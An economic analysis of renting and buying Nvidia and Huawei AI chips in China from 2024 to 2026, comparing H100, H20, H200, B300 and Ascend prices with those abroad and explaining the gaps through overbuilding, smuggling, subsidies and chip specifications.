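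The 75,000 yuan price may also have included tax. The price-reporting company SMM defines its monthly rate for an H100 server in western China as including 13% value-added tax and the GPUs' electricity, but not operations and maintenance. If the 75,000 yuan included tax on the same basis, the price before tax was about $1.59 per GPU-hour. Customers who had to pay separately for operations and maintenance would lose some of that saving. SMM's definition dates from 2026, and sellers in 2024 may have quoted prices differently.

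The table converts the main quotes at 7.14 yuan to the dollar. It includes the price list of CTyun, the cloud arm of the state-owned China Telecom. The list is undated, so it is better evidence of how contract terms affect prices than of price levels in 2024. The last row shows the internal charges of HKUST(GZ), a university in Guangzhou, from its *Resource Pricing (HPC Phase I & II)* (2024).

| Chip and seller | Date | Price as quoted | Dollars per GPU-hour |
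|---|---|---|---|
| A100, four small providers | September 2024 | $6 per server-hour | $0.75 |
| A100, CTyun, by the hour | Undated | 21.3 yuan per GPU-hour | $2.98 |
| A100, CTyun, by the month | Undated | 10,229 yuan per GPU-month | $1.96 |
| A100, CTyun, three-year commitment | Undated | Half the monthly price | $0.98 |
| H100, market rate | Before the fall | 120,000–180,000 yuan per server-month | $2.88–4.32 |
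| H100, market rate | October 2024 | 75,000 yuan per server-month | $1.80 |
| A800, HKUST(GZ), own users | September 2024 | 1.60–4.00 yuan per GPU-hour | $0.22–0.56 |

By October 2024, Chinese customers were paying $1.80 per GPU-hour for H100s, 5% to 14% less than customers abroad. In SemiAnalysis' survey of the international market, one-year H100 contracts cost $1.90 to $2.10 per GPU-hour in the fourth quarter, down from $2.50 to $3.10 in the first. Before prices fell, Chinese customers paid from about as much as customers abroad to 39% more than the top of the first-quarter range.

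The October discount is about 40% relative to the survey's on-demand prices for the fourth quarter, and could be as much as 50% once Chinese tax is excluded. But someone who rents a whole server by the month is more like a contract customer than an hourly one, so the smaller discount estimates are probably more accurate. The H100 was cheaper to rent in China in late 2024, but perhaps only slightly.

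The evidence for 2025 is weaker than it looks, because KrASIA's report already had the 75,000-yuan figure in October 2024, so the "current" price in the March 2025 article may have been five months old. If the rent stayed near that level, the discount disappeared during 2025 because prices fell elsewhere, where one-year contracts were down to between $1.45 and $2.00 by December, and not because rents rose in China. A supplier in Inner Mongolia was offering H100 servers at 80,000 yuan in July 2026, according to SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026), which is consistent with rents in China staying fairly flat.

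### Empty data centres and waiting customers

China's data-centre boom began in 2022 with a government project called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". It encouraged construction in the western provinces, where energy is cheaper, to serve the big eastern cities. A national plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a target of more than 300 exaflops of computing by 2025 (one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). The country had reached 246 exaflops by June 2024, according to *Tech war* (Pan, 2024).

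After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, data centre builders in China turned to AI. TechSpot reports that more than 500 projects were announced in 2023 and 2024, and that at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024. Local officials wanted growth to show their superiors, and companies with no experience of AI joined in. One investor TechSpot describes had been a real estate contractor. Sun reports 791 tenders for AI computing centres in the first half of 2024, five times as many as a year earlier. The state investment that Reuters found in procurement documents rose tenfold from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023.

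Demand did not keep pace. Sun gives a utilisation rate of 32% for GPUs in these centres in the first half of 2024, but the English text puts the number of GPUs in the billions, an obvious error that makes its figures less reliable. The same article also gives an estimate of "less than 60%". In July 2025 four people told Reuters that utilisation was around 20% to 30%. A figure of under 5% also circulated, but Pan's report makes clear that it covers ordinary processors in privately held servers, not GPUs.

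At the same time, some customers could not get enough computing power. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) relayed a report that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were telling corporate customers with heavy AI workloads to wait. This shortage could coexist with idle GPUs because GPUs in small, scattered centres are a poor substitute for GPUs in one place. According to Sun, training a large model typically takes 64 to 256 servers on a fast shared network. The leading developers wanted tens of thousands of GPUs. Helen Fang, an analyst at the bank HSBC, told Pan that the idle centres tended to be outside the major cities or too small for mainstream demand.

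Demand was also shifting from training models to building applications. Of the 188 generative AI models that Chinese regulators had approved by October 2024, only about 10% were still in training, according to figures Sun cites, and nearly half of the developers had turned to applications. DeepSeek's success with a cheaper model in early 2025 pushed more companies toward applications. These work best from data centres near their users, and many centres in western China had missed even the government's target of a 20-millisecond delay.

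Some of the idle machines used chips from companies other than Nvidia. Many government-backed projects had tacit orders to favour Chinese chips, and a former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that customers who wanted to use foreign models still needed Nvidia cards. Utilisation figures for all centres therefore probably overstate how many A100s and H100s were idle. But an industry insider quoted by Sun said that both Nvidia and Chinese clusters were underused.

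Downward pressure on rents lengthened the time Chinese owners needed to recover the price of a server. At the peak, a server bought for 3.2 million yuan and rented at 180,000 yuan a month would earn back its price in about 18 months of full use, before running costs. In late 2024, a 2.3-million-yuan server rented at 75,000 yuan a month would take 31 months. At 30% utilisation it would take eight and a half years, by which time the chips would be obsolete. An American owner who paid $300,000 for a server and got $2.00 per GPU-hour needed about 26 months of full use.

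Few people would buy a server on the Chinese terms, but those who already owned one did better to accept almost any rent that covered electricity and upkeep than to leave it idle. TechSpot reports that some operators left their data centres idle because running them would have lost money, which suggests that rents in some places had come close to the cost of electricity and upkeep.

Beijing treated the surplus computing capacity as waste. Over 100 projects were cancelled in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The state planning agency barred local governments from small computing projects and wanted new centres to show purchase agreements and a minimum rate of use. Officials also planned to sell the surplus through a national cloud service and standardise connections between public centres by 2028. This was difficult because the service would have to combine Nvidia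 and Huawei chips.

### Smuggling, cheap power and subsidies

Without leaks in the export controls, there would have been few H100s in China to rent. Traders sent servers and chips from Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia through Hong Kong to Shenzhen, according to TrendForce, and sellers advertised H100s on ordinary shopping sites. Each intermediary took a margin. In September 2024, a single H100 cost $23,000 to $30,000 in Shenzhen's electronics market, compared with an official Nvidia price of $20,000 to $23,000, according to Tom's Hardware. Owners in China had paid more for the chips but rented them out for less than owners in the United States, so lower hardware prices cannot explain the lower rents.

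A worldwide glut helps explain why rental prices fell in China, but not why they were lower than in the United States, because it lowered American prices too. Willison (2024) summarised an analysis by Eugene Cheah, founder of the AI hosting company Featherless, which found that H100 rental prices had fallen from $8 an hour to $2 as the market moved from shortage to oversupply. Local overbuilding helps explain why Chinese prices fell further.

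Cheap electricity accounted for little of the difference in rental prices. An NVIDIA brochure (2021) gives a power draw of 32.5 kilowatts for five eight-GPU A100 servers, or 6.5 kilowatts each. With another 30% for cooling and other losses, electricity at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour costs about 68 cents an hour per server. Even free power would have accounted for only a sixth of the $4 difference in hourly rental price between the Chinese and American servers.

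Subsidies are harder to judge because they came in different forms. Local governments gave start-ups computing vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000, according to TechPowerUp. At the October 2024 rent, $140,000 would pay for one H100 server for 13 months. But vouchers go to customers, and giving customers more to spend would, if anything, raise the advertised price. In Zhengzhou, a newly built centre handed out free vouchers and still struggled to find users.

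A local government that has paid for a data centre to meet a growth target may not insist on a commercial return, so the centre can charge too little to recover its construction cost. Such funding probably lowered rents, mostly by adding to the overbuilding. An institution that does not have to recover the cost of its machines from users can charge very little, as HKUST(GZ) does at 22 to 56 cents for an A800-hour. These are not market prices, and nothing in the reporting on the four small A100 providers indicates that those providers had such support.

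### Why the chips stayed in China

Smuggled servers are awkward to export because the owner may lack papers and a warranty, and smugglers had scraped the serial numbers off some GPUs to avoid detection. If Chinese owners could have easily sent their servers to countries where rents were higher, some would have done so until rents evened out.

Purchase prices weaken this explanation, at least for 2024. An H100 server nominally sold for about $322,000 in China that November, more than the official price abroad, so an owner who wanted to sell had no reason to ship it abroad. The same was true of the A100, which online sellers in China often offered at slightly above foreign prices.

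Those were asking prices, though, and Xiao Li, the former contractor quoted by TechSpot, said, "Everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers." If a seller could not get 2.3 million yuan, the barrier to resale abroad may have mattered after all, but the available prices are not enough to tell whether it did.

Demand from abroad did not close the price gap either. An American start-up could in principle have saved $4 an hour by renting a server in China over the network for $6 an hour. But it would have had to accept long network delays, send its data and model to an unfamiliar Chinese company, and perhaps depend on smuggled hardware. Chinese providers therefore competed mainly for Chinese customers, and there were too few of them.

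### What a $6 server lacked

The cheap servers may also have been less reliable. Sun quotes a technical expert at one centre as saying that speculators from outside the industry had put hoarded GPUs into data centres but could not keep them stable. Instability can have large effects when many servers work on one model, because they must constantly exchange results. An Lin of Alibaba Cloud told Sun that a brief network disturbance can halve the GPUs' utilisation.

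If poor operation meant that a $6 server did only 60% as much work per hour as a well-run one, the same work would cost $10, erasing the discount. No published test of the four providers shows whether anything like this happened. A customer who needed only one server would have avoided most of these problems, since its eight GPUs communicate inside the machine. Lower quality is therefore a good reason to doubt that a big developer could have saved 40% by moving its training to small Chinese clouds, but a university group or small start-up may well have saved that much.

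### Why the large Chinese clouds charged more

Alibaba and ByteDance could not easily use smuggled GPUs, the cheapest source of chips. People in the industry told the Financial Times that large companies were reluctant to use them because of regulatory compliance, while small providers worried less. A reseller with a few dozen servers could close and reopen under another name, but a large cloud company caught with smuggled chips risked its business abroad and its supply of the Nvidia products it could still buy legally.

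Compliance therefore limited how many servers the large clouds had. They could keep the A100s, A800s and H800s they had imported legally but could not add to them. TechPowerUp reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had also become less willing to rent out their AI servers because they needed them for long training runs of their own models. Their rental prices had to cover the value of the work they gave up by renting servers to outsiders.

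The large providers were also selling a different service. TrendForce notes that they emphasised stability and security, which matter more to a bank or a big manufacturer than a few dollars an hour. Part of the price gap between large and small providers also depends on how long the customer commits. On CTyun's list, the equivalent of eight A100s costs $23.87 an hour with no commitment, $15.70 by the month and $7.85 on a three-year commitment. The no-commitment price is four times what the small providers asked, while the three-year price is only 31% more.

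## What does an H20 cost to rent, and how much work does it do for the money?

In 2024 the large Chinese cloud providers could still buy H20s. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth, so it is poorly suited to training models but often good for running them. Hourly rent is therefore a poor measure of the H20's value unless the type of work is taken into account.

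### What buyers paid

*China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* (Mo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, or roughly $12,000 a chip. That is more than half the official price of an H100, but the H20 does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second, so buyers presumably wanted it for its memory.

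After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese companies were rushing to order H20s by late February, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings*. The H20 suited R1 unusually well. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and DeepSeek stores most of them in one byte each, so the model takes up about 670 gigabytes. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of GPU memory and can hold the whole model, while one with eight H100s has only 640.

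The asking price for one H20 was then around 100,000 yuan ($14,000), according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's H20 AI Accelerators Are Reportedly Facing A Shortage In China*. If that price excluded value-added tax, it was a sixth higher than the 2024 average. If it included the tax, the chip cost $12,400 before tax, hardly more than the 2024 average.

Server prices are better evidence of a shortage. In March 2025 the asking price for an eight-GPU H20 server was about 1.1 million yuan ($154,000), at least 100,000 yuan more than at the start of the year, according to the brokerage Futu. The server maker H3C warned of a shortage the same month.

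Firm prices are hard to find after that. The April 2025 licence requirement should have made H20s more expensive in China, and the US decision in July to allow sales should have made them cheaper, but we can't measure either effect without dated quotes. Once China began refusing imports late that year, the number of H20s in the country was roughly fixed.

### Estimating the rent

Reliable market rents for the H20 are also hard to find, so the best available figure is an estimate based on the server's price. In late 2024, an H100 server in China cost 2.3 million yuan and rented for 75,000 yuan a month, or 3.3% of its price. At the same ratio, a 1.1-million-yuan H20 server would rent for about 36,000 yuan a month.

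Owners could ask for higher rents in 2026. An H200 server bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million by April 2026, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) reported that the asking rent for such a server reached 140,000 yuan a month in August, or 4.7% of its April value. At the same ratio, an H20 server would rent for about 51,000 yuan a month.

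The estimate is therefore 36,000 to 51,000 yuan a month, or $0.86 to $1.22 per GPU-hour. It could easily be wrong, because it applies a March 2025 server price to a later market. Since then, higher memory chip prices have probably raised the value of an H20 server, while age has lowered it.

### Two limits on the work

To run a language model, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and then do arithmetic with them. The slower of these two steps limits how fast the model runs.

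A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes from memory. That takes at least 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 20.9 on an H100, which limits them to 57 and 48 tokens a second. Each token also requires two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which the H20 can do in half a millisecond. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle about 97% of the time, so the H100's much faster units don't speed up this task.

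When reading the user's prompt, however, the chip can process all the tokens together, so it fetches each parameter once and uses it thousands of times. A 4,000-token prompt needs 560 trillion operations, which take at least 1.9 seconds on the H20 and 0.3 seconds on the H100. Someone asking a short question might not notice the difference, but a coding agent that repeatedly reads long files would be much slower on the H20.

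Training resembles reading prompts. The chip works through large amounts of text at once, so arithmetic speed usually matters most.

### The price of arithmetic and of bandwidth

Dividing a chip's hourly rent by its arithmetic speed gives the price of a petaflop-hour, which is an hour of arithmetic at a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second. Dividing the rent by the chip's memory bandwidth gives the price of an hour of bandwidth at one terabyte per second.

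| Chip and date | Kind of price | Yuan per server-month | Dollars per GPU-hour | Dollars per petaflop-hour | Dollars per TB/s for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, China | Estimate | 36,000–51,000 | 0.86–1.22 | 5.83–8.26 | 0.22–0.31 |
| H100, China, July 2026 | Asking | 75,000–80,000 | 1.80–1.92 | 1.82–1.94 | 0.54–0.57 |
| H200, China, August 2026 | Asking | 140,000 | 3.36 | 3.39 | 0.70 |
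| H100, neocloud index, October 2026 | Completed rentals | – | 2.74 | 2.77 | 0.82 |

The Chinese H100 and H200 rents come from SMM, and the neocloud index comes from EconoTimes. All yuan prices are converted to dollars at the 2024 exchange rate of 7.14 yuan per dollar. A stronger yuan would raise every Chinese price in dollars by the same proportion, so comparisons between Chinese rents would not change.

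By these figures, renting an H20 in China costs three to four and a half times as much per unit of arithmetic as renting an H100 there, but about half as much per unit of bandwidth.

That conclusion holds even if the estimated rent is far off. If an H100 server rents for 77,500 yuan a month, the middle of the July range, an H20 server would match its arithmetic per yuan only at 11,600 yuan a month. At that rent, it would take almost eight years to cover the server's price of 1.1 million yuan. The H20 would keep its advantage in bandwidth per yuan unless it rented for more than 92,500 yuan a month, which would cover the server's price in a year. The true rent is very probably between these two figures.

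Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² operations, at about six operations per parameter for each token. If chips reach 40% of their peak speed, the run takes 29,500 H100-hours and costs $55,000 at the July rent. The same run takes 197,000 H20-hours and costs $170,000 to $241,000. The H20 might get closer to its peak, because its memory and its links to other chips are fast relative to its arithmetic. But even at 100% of peak, the run would cost at least $68,000 on H20s.

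The H200's Chinese rent was 75% to 87% higher than the H100's, although the H200 does arithmetic at the same speed and has only 43% more bandwidth. Nebius charges only 20% more for an H200, according to the list prices TMTPost reported. Memory capacity may explain some of the Chinese premium. The H200 has 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80, and at these rents each gigabyte costs about 2.3 or 2.4 cents an hour on both chips. The match could be a coincidence, since H200s are also newer. If Chinese customers do pay for capacity, the H20's 96 gigabytes would let its owners charge more than the estimate above.

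### How many users share the chip

The H20's advantage in generating text depends on how many requests it handles together. A provider can produce the next token for many users at once, a practice called batching. The chip then reads the parameters once for the whole batch but does the arithmetic separately for each user. If each parameter takes two bytes and two operations:

time to read = 2 × parameters ÷ bandwidth

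time to calculate = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed

Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck when the batch size exceeds arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth. That threshold is 37 requests for the H20 (148 ÷ 4.0) and about 295 for the H100 (989 ÷ 3.35). One-byte parameters give the same thresholds, because the chips also do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast. Past 37 requests, an H20 produces no more text per second, while an H100's output keeps rising until its batch is eight times as large.

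| Requests handled together | H20's output compared with an H100's | Cost per token on an H20 compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–37 | 119% | 39–55% |
| 64 | 69% | 67–95% |
| 128 | 35% | 135–191% |
| 300 | 15% | 310–440% |

The cost column uses the estimated H20 rents and an H100 rent of 77,500 yuan. The H20 stops being cheaper than the H100 somewhere between 67 and 95 simultaneous requests. A hospital or mid-sized company running a model for its own staff may never get that many requests at once, while a popular chatbot easily gets more.

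These are ceilings calculated from data sheets, and real software falls short of them on both chips. The calculation also leaves out two things that favour the H20. First, the chip must reread each conversation's stored intermediate results for every new token, and it can't share that reading between users, so long conversations need extra bandwidth. Second, models such as R1 use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and different users' tokens need different parts, so it takes a larger batch before much of the reading is shared. For such models the H20 could remain the cheaper chip well beyond 95 requests.

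By August 2026, demand in China for running models, the work the H20 does best, was growing faster than demand for training alone, according to 虎嗅网's *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？* (2026), an article on the profits of the rental business.

### Huawei's older chip looks like a bargain

The 910B2 has the clearest rental prices of Huawei's Ascend chips. In July 2026, two operators were asking 13,500 and 15,000 yuan a month for a server with eight of these chips, according to SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026). Publicly advertised rents were about 22,000 yuan, before discounts for committing to a year.

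A 910C joins two 910B chips in one package, so a 910B2 is roughly half of a 910C. The 910C is usually specified at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 3.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which puts the 910B2 at roughly 390 trillion operations and 1.6 terabytes per second. The 910C figures fit a SemiAnalysis comparison reported in *有钱也买不到？* (佳明, 2026), in which a Huawei system of 384 910Cs has 1.7 times the arithmetic speed and 2.1 times the bandwidth of a 72-chip Nvidia Blackwell system.

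| | Dollars per GPU-hour | Dollars per petaflop-hour | Dollars per TB/s for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B2, operators' quotes | 0.32–0.36 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.20–0.22 |
| Ascend 910B2, advertised price | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| H100, China | 1.80–1.92 | 1.82–1.94 | 0.54–0.57 |

At the operators' prices, the 910B2 costs less than half as much as an H100 on both measures. It is also much cheaper than the H20 for arithmetic and at least as cheap for bandwidth. Yet SMM found that the 910B2 was selling badly in a year when H100s and H200s were scarce.

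Weaker real performance accounts for some of this. In the DeepSeek assessment that McGuire cites, the 910C reached 60% of an H100's performance. Based on its specifications, it should have reached 79% if arithmetic was the limit and 96% if bandwidth was. So it delivered at most about three-quarters of its specified performance relative to an H100. If the 910B2 has the same shortfall, its arithmetic effectively costs $1.09 to $1.21 per petaflop-hour at the operators' prices and $1.78 at the advertised price. The advertised price is then close to the H100's, but the operators' prices are still about 40% lower.

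### What a specification leaves out

Most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips and its programming platform, CUDA. A customer who switches to Ascend has to adapt the code, find out why some of it runs slowly, and check that the results are still right. 虎嗅网 reports that even the newer Ascend 950, which can run the mainstream models, still causes compatibility problems. 佳明 is more positive, saying that one version of the 950 supports over 90% of CUDA's core interfaces. But that figure counts functions, and a program that needs a missing function will not run until someone rewrites the program.

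Switching from H100s to 910B2s can cost more than it saves. Based on the DeepSeek result, replacing one H100 server takes about three and a third 910B2 servers. Together they rent for 45,000 to 50,000 yuan a month, compared with 77,500 for the H100 server, a saving of around $4,000 to $4,500 a month. For a customer with one or two servers, that probably would not pay for one experienced engineer to do the conversion.

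A customer with a hundred servers would save enough to hire a team, but would usually need all the machines on one fast network. The 910B2 deals were failing because of this requirement. According to SMM, the interested companies already had Ascend servers in their own data centres and wanted to add the rented ones to the same cluster. The operators' servers were in other buildings and could not easily be moved. SMM concluded that price was not the main obstacle.

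Reliability also matters more in a large cluster. When one server fails, a training run normally stops and restarts from the last saved copy. If each server fails once in 500 days, a cluster of 250 will be interrupted every two days. Using three times as many servers for the same work triples the number of interruptions, even if each Ascend server is as dependable as an Nvidia one.

Power use matters less to the customer than software does, because electricity is only a small part of the rent. The 384-chip Huawei system reportedly uses about four times as much power as the Nvidia system it was compared with, or 2.4 times as much per operation.

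### The 910C and the 950

The 910C was hard to get in 2026. 佳明 describes buyers in August paying more than 30% over the normal price on the resale market. Rental prices are harder to find for the 910C than for the 910B2, but the DeepSeek result allows an estimate. With H100 servers renting for 77,500 yuan a month, an eight-chip 910C server is worth up to about 46,500 yuan a month, minus the cost of switching.

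Customers have only just begun to rent the Ascend 950. SMM reported in August that the market expected 950 clusters to ease the shortage of high-end computing in the fourth quarter. A cluster in Shantou went into service on 13 November, and Huawei Cloud opened a 950 service to overseas customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The Shantou operator charges by the token, so its prices aren't directly comparable with hourly rents.

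Huawei makes two versions of the 950, one for each of the two limits described above. The 950PR is meant for reading prompts and for recommendation systems, where arithmetic matters most. The 950DT has much faster memory. It does a thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second and has 144 gigabytes of memory with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to *海外的AI企业，怎么租用汕头的昇腾算力啊？* (灵感装备间, 2026). That article is machine-written, but its figures match the roadmap Huawei published in September 2025. The 950DT therefore has the same memory bandwidth as the H20 and 3.4 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed.

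By September 2026 Huawei had raised its indicative price for a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan, 20% to 50% above the level of two months earlier, because high-bandwidth memory was scarce and expensive, according to 新浪网's *单卡最高超25万，华为AI芯片大涨价！* (2026). Buyers were paying at least 62,500 yuan for each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 25,000 for an H20 in early 2025. Per unit of computing power, the Huawei card was about a quarter cheaper. Memory prices rose sharply in the 18 months between the two prices, so an H20 bought in September 2026 would probably also have cost more than its earlier price of 100,000 yuan. But it would have had to cost at least two and a half times that much for the 950DT to be the cheaper source of bandwidth.

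## What does it cost to rent or buy a controlled GPU inside China in 2026?

In 2026, rents for controlled GPUs in China moved close to those abroad, while the purchase price of the newest models rose far above the American price. In August, an eight-GPU H100 server in China rented for 76,000 yuan a month, or $1.94 per GPU-hour, compared with $2 to $3 abroad. In October, dealers in Shenzhen were asking more than 17 million yuan, about $2.5 million, for an eight-GPU B300 server that sold for about $550,000 in the United States. A buyer who rented out that server at the highest published Chinese rate for a B300 would need more than seven years to recover the Shenzhen price.

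The yuan strengthened over this period, so the conversions below use 7.1 yuan to the dollar for late 2025, 6.83 for April 2026 and 6.7 from June onwards. The H20 comparison used the 2024 rate of 7.14 throughout, so the same summer rents are about 7% higher in dollars here.

### Rents, chip by chip

The H100 has the longest series of rental quotes. TrendForce, citing a Chinese report, says an H100 server typically rented for 50,000 to 60,000 yuan a month before the recent rise, and occasionally for as little as 40,000. It says the rent had reached 80,000 to 90,000 yuan by April 2026. Rents therefore dipped between October 2024, when the quote was 75,000 yuan, and July 2026, when it was 80,000.

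Those ranges imply a rise of 50% to 60%, but the same report gives an increase of 20% to 30% since October 2025. The newer range includes rack space, which probably explains the difference. At the $200 a month per kilowatt assumed earlier, space for a 10-kilowatt server costs about 14,000 yuan a month. Adding that to the older quotes gives 64,000 to 74,000 yuan, which reduces the implied rise to between 22% and 25%.

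In late 2025, H100s in China rented for $1.21 to $1.45 per GPU-hour without rack space, below nearly all of the $1.45 to $1.95 that one-year contracts cost abroad in October. Including rack space raises the Chinese rent to between $1.54 and $1.78, well inside the foreign range, so most of the Chinese discount on H100s had probably disappeared before 2026 began.

Rents abroad then rose quickly. In the spring, SemiAnalysis found that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. By early August, H100s abroad were approaching $3 an hour and B200s cost $5.50 to $5.80, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise*. The Chinese H100 quotes did not rise as much. The 76,000-yuan offer, which SMM reported on 6 August, was from a data centre in Zhejiang for a one-year commitment.

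H200 rents rose faster. They were usually 120,000 to 135,000 yuan a month, and SMM reported 140,000 in August. At the end of August, 虎嗅网 quoted a lessor that charged Chinese customers up to 105,000 yuan, a quarter less than SMM's figure. The lessor is based in Melbourne and runs sites in Malaysia and Thailand, so its servers may not have been in China.

*Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, a Reuters report by Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), gives the best public figure for renting a B300 in China. In April, server rents had risen as high as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or $4.76 per GPU-hour. Abroad, the B200's spot price was $4.95 that week and the H200's was about $1.80 lower, according to *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026). The B200 is a reasonable stand-in for the B300 because neoclouds listed the two at prices within a few percent of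 each other that spring. However, Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* found that prices were not as close in larger, privately negotiated deals.

| Chip and date | Chinese quote (yuan per server-month) | Dollars per GPU-hour | Price abroad (dollars per GPU-hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, late 2025 | 50,000–60,000, probably without rack space | 1.21–1.45 | 1.45–1.95, one-year contract |
| H100, April 2026 | 80,000–90,000 | 2.01–2.26 | 2.00–2.70, one-year contract in March |
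| H100, August 2026 | 76,000 | 1.94 | 2–3, market rate |
| H200, August 2026 | 140,000 | 3.58 | 4.50, Nebius list price |
| B200, August 2026, existing lease | 100,000 | 2.56 | 5.50–5.80, market rate |
| B300, April 2026 | Up to 190,000 | 4.76 | 4.95, B200 spot price |

The Nebius price, from TMTPost, predates the October increase. It is the no-commitment rate, so a Chinese customer on a yearly contract would probably pay less.

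The B200 row comes from an SMM headline of 3 August about six servers for sale with a tenant paying 100,000 yuan a month for each. A B200 has more than twice the arithmetic speed of an H200, yet this tenant was paying 29% less than the going rate for H200s, most likely because the lease dated from before the price rise. According to 虎嗅网, customers for high-end training chips usually have to sign for one to three years, so the average rent that Chinese companies pay is probably well below the newest quotes.

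A Financial Times survey in June found that GPU rents inside China matched or exceeded American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The quotes in the table fit "matched" better than "exceeded". Usually only the Chinese prices include tax, which widens the difference. Without the 13% value-added tax, the August rent was about $3.17 for an H200 and $1.72 for an H100.

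In September, SMM began publishing a composite index that converts rents for H100s, A100s, H20s, Huawei 910Bs and RTX 4090 gaming cards into the price of an equivalent amount of H100 time. On 20 November the index was 16.535 yuan per GPU-hour, according to Yicai's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*. That is $2.47 with tax or $2.18 without, and it may already include some effect of that month's US rules on remote access. The neocloud H100 index from EconoTimes was $2.74 in mid-October. The Chinese index works out to about 97,000 yuan per server per month, 27% above the August offer from Zhejiang, although an average of five kinds of chip is a weak guide to the price of any one of them.

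### A five-year-old server triples in price

Most public evidence on the A100 concerns purchase prices. In June, Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that the price of an A100 server had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. That is about $90,000 at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, though the article converts it to both $82,000 and $67,000. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with a Blackwell chip, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026.

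The A100 price looks less extreme compared with the rent the machine can earn. At the foreign spot price of $1.64 per GPU-hour and 80% use, eight A100s bring in about $7,700 a month. A buyer who paid $90,000 and could charge that rate would recover the money in a year, before electricity and upkeep. At the late-2025 price, it would have taken less than four months. So the old price was very low for what the machine could do, perhaps because sellers expected newer chips to replace it, and the tripling partly corrected that.

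### Cloud price rises and the figures for demand

The large Chinese cloud providers raised prices in the spring, mostly by less than the independent lessors did. TrendForce reports that Alibaba Cloud raised prices by 5% to 34% for its AI chip products and by 30% for one file storage service, from 18 April. The chip products included the Zhenwu 810E, which Alibaba's own chip division designs, so the range is not specific to Nvidia hardware. Tencent Cloud raised its list prices for AI computing by 5% from 9 May. JD Cloud promised in March to keep its core product prices unchanged.

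As elsewhere, list prices can understate a shortage, because large clouds can ration GPUs by cutting discounts or turning customers away. Small lessors raise their quoted prices instead.

Most Chinese articles repeat demand figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Huxiu (虎嗅网) cites CAICT's estimate that demand for AI computing in China rose 417% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, while supply rose 128%. The rental market was worth 68 billion yuan in the quarter, up 62%, and CAICT expected it to exceed 260 billion yuan for the year.

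Those growth rates do not by themselves show a shortage, because demand started far below supply. Suppose there were 100 units of supply in early 2025 and customers used 30, the top of the range that Reuters' sources gave that year. Growth at CAICT's rates would bring supply to 228 units and demand to 155 a year later, leaving almost a third of the capacity idle. *算力租赁概念反复活跃，美利云3连板*, a market note from TMTPost's Chinese edition (钛媒体), describes the 128% as growth in "effective" supply. If CAICT had already excluded idle machines, the shortage would be real, but the note does not define "effective".

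The revenue figure is also hard to reconcile with the rise in rents over the same period. If customers had rented 128% more computing for only 62% more money, the average price per unit would have fallen by 29%. CAICT may be counting machines that companies own and use themselves, or a growing share of cheap domestic chips.

Demand for running models grew. China's National Data Administration counted over 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, according to TrendForce. But customers wanted particular chips in particular places. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said in November that surplus and shortage existed at the same time, according to Yicai's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. That was also true in 2024, but good Nvidia servers were in surplus then and in short supply in 2026.

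### The price of a B300 server

Four news organisations supplied most of the B300 price series, each from its own interviews with people in the trade. Reuters gives the prices for late 2025 and April. The Financial Times followed in June with interviews of chip traders, which OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* summarises. The August price comes from *B300半年涨三倍*, an industry column on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). The last two prices come from *倒卖B300*, a report on B300 dealers in the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志).

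| Date | Asking price, immediate delivery (million yuan) | In US dollars | Multiple of the US price | First source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 | $0.56 million | 1.1 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 | $0.81–1.02 million | 1.5–1.9 | 财经杂志; Pan and colleagues for the 7 million |
| June 2026 | over 8 | $1.19 million | 2.2 | Financial Times |
| 3 August 2026 | over 12 | $1.79 million | 3.3 | 雷峰网 |
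| September 2026 | over 15 | $2.24 million | 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
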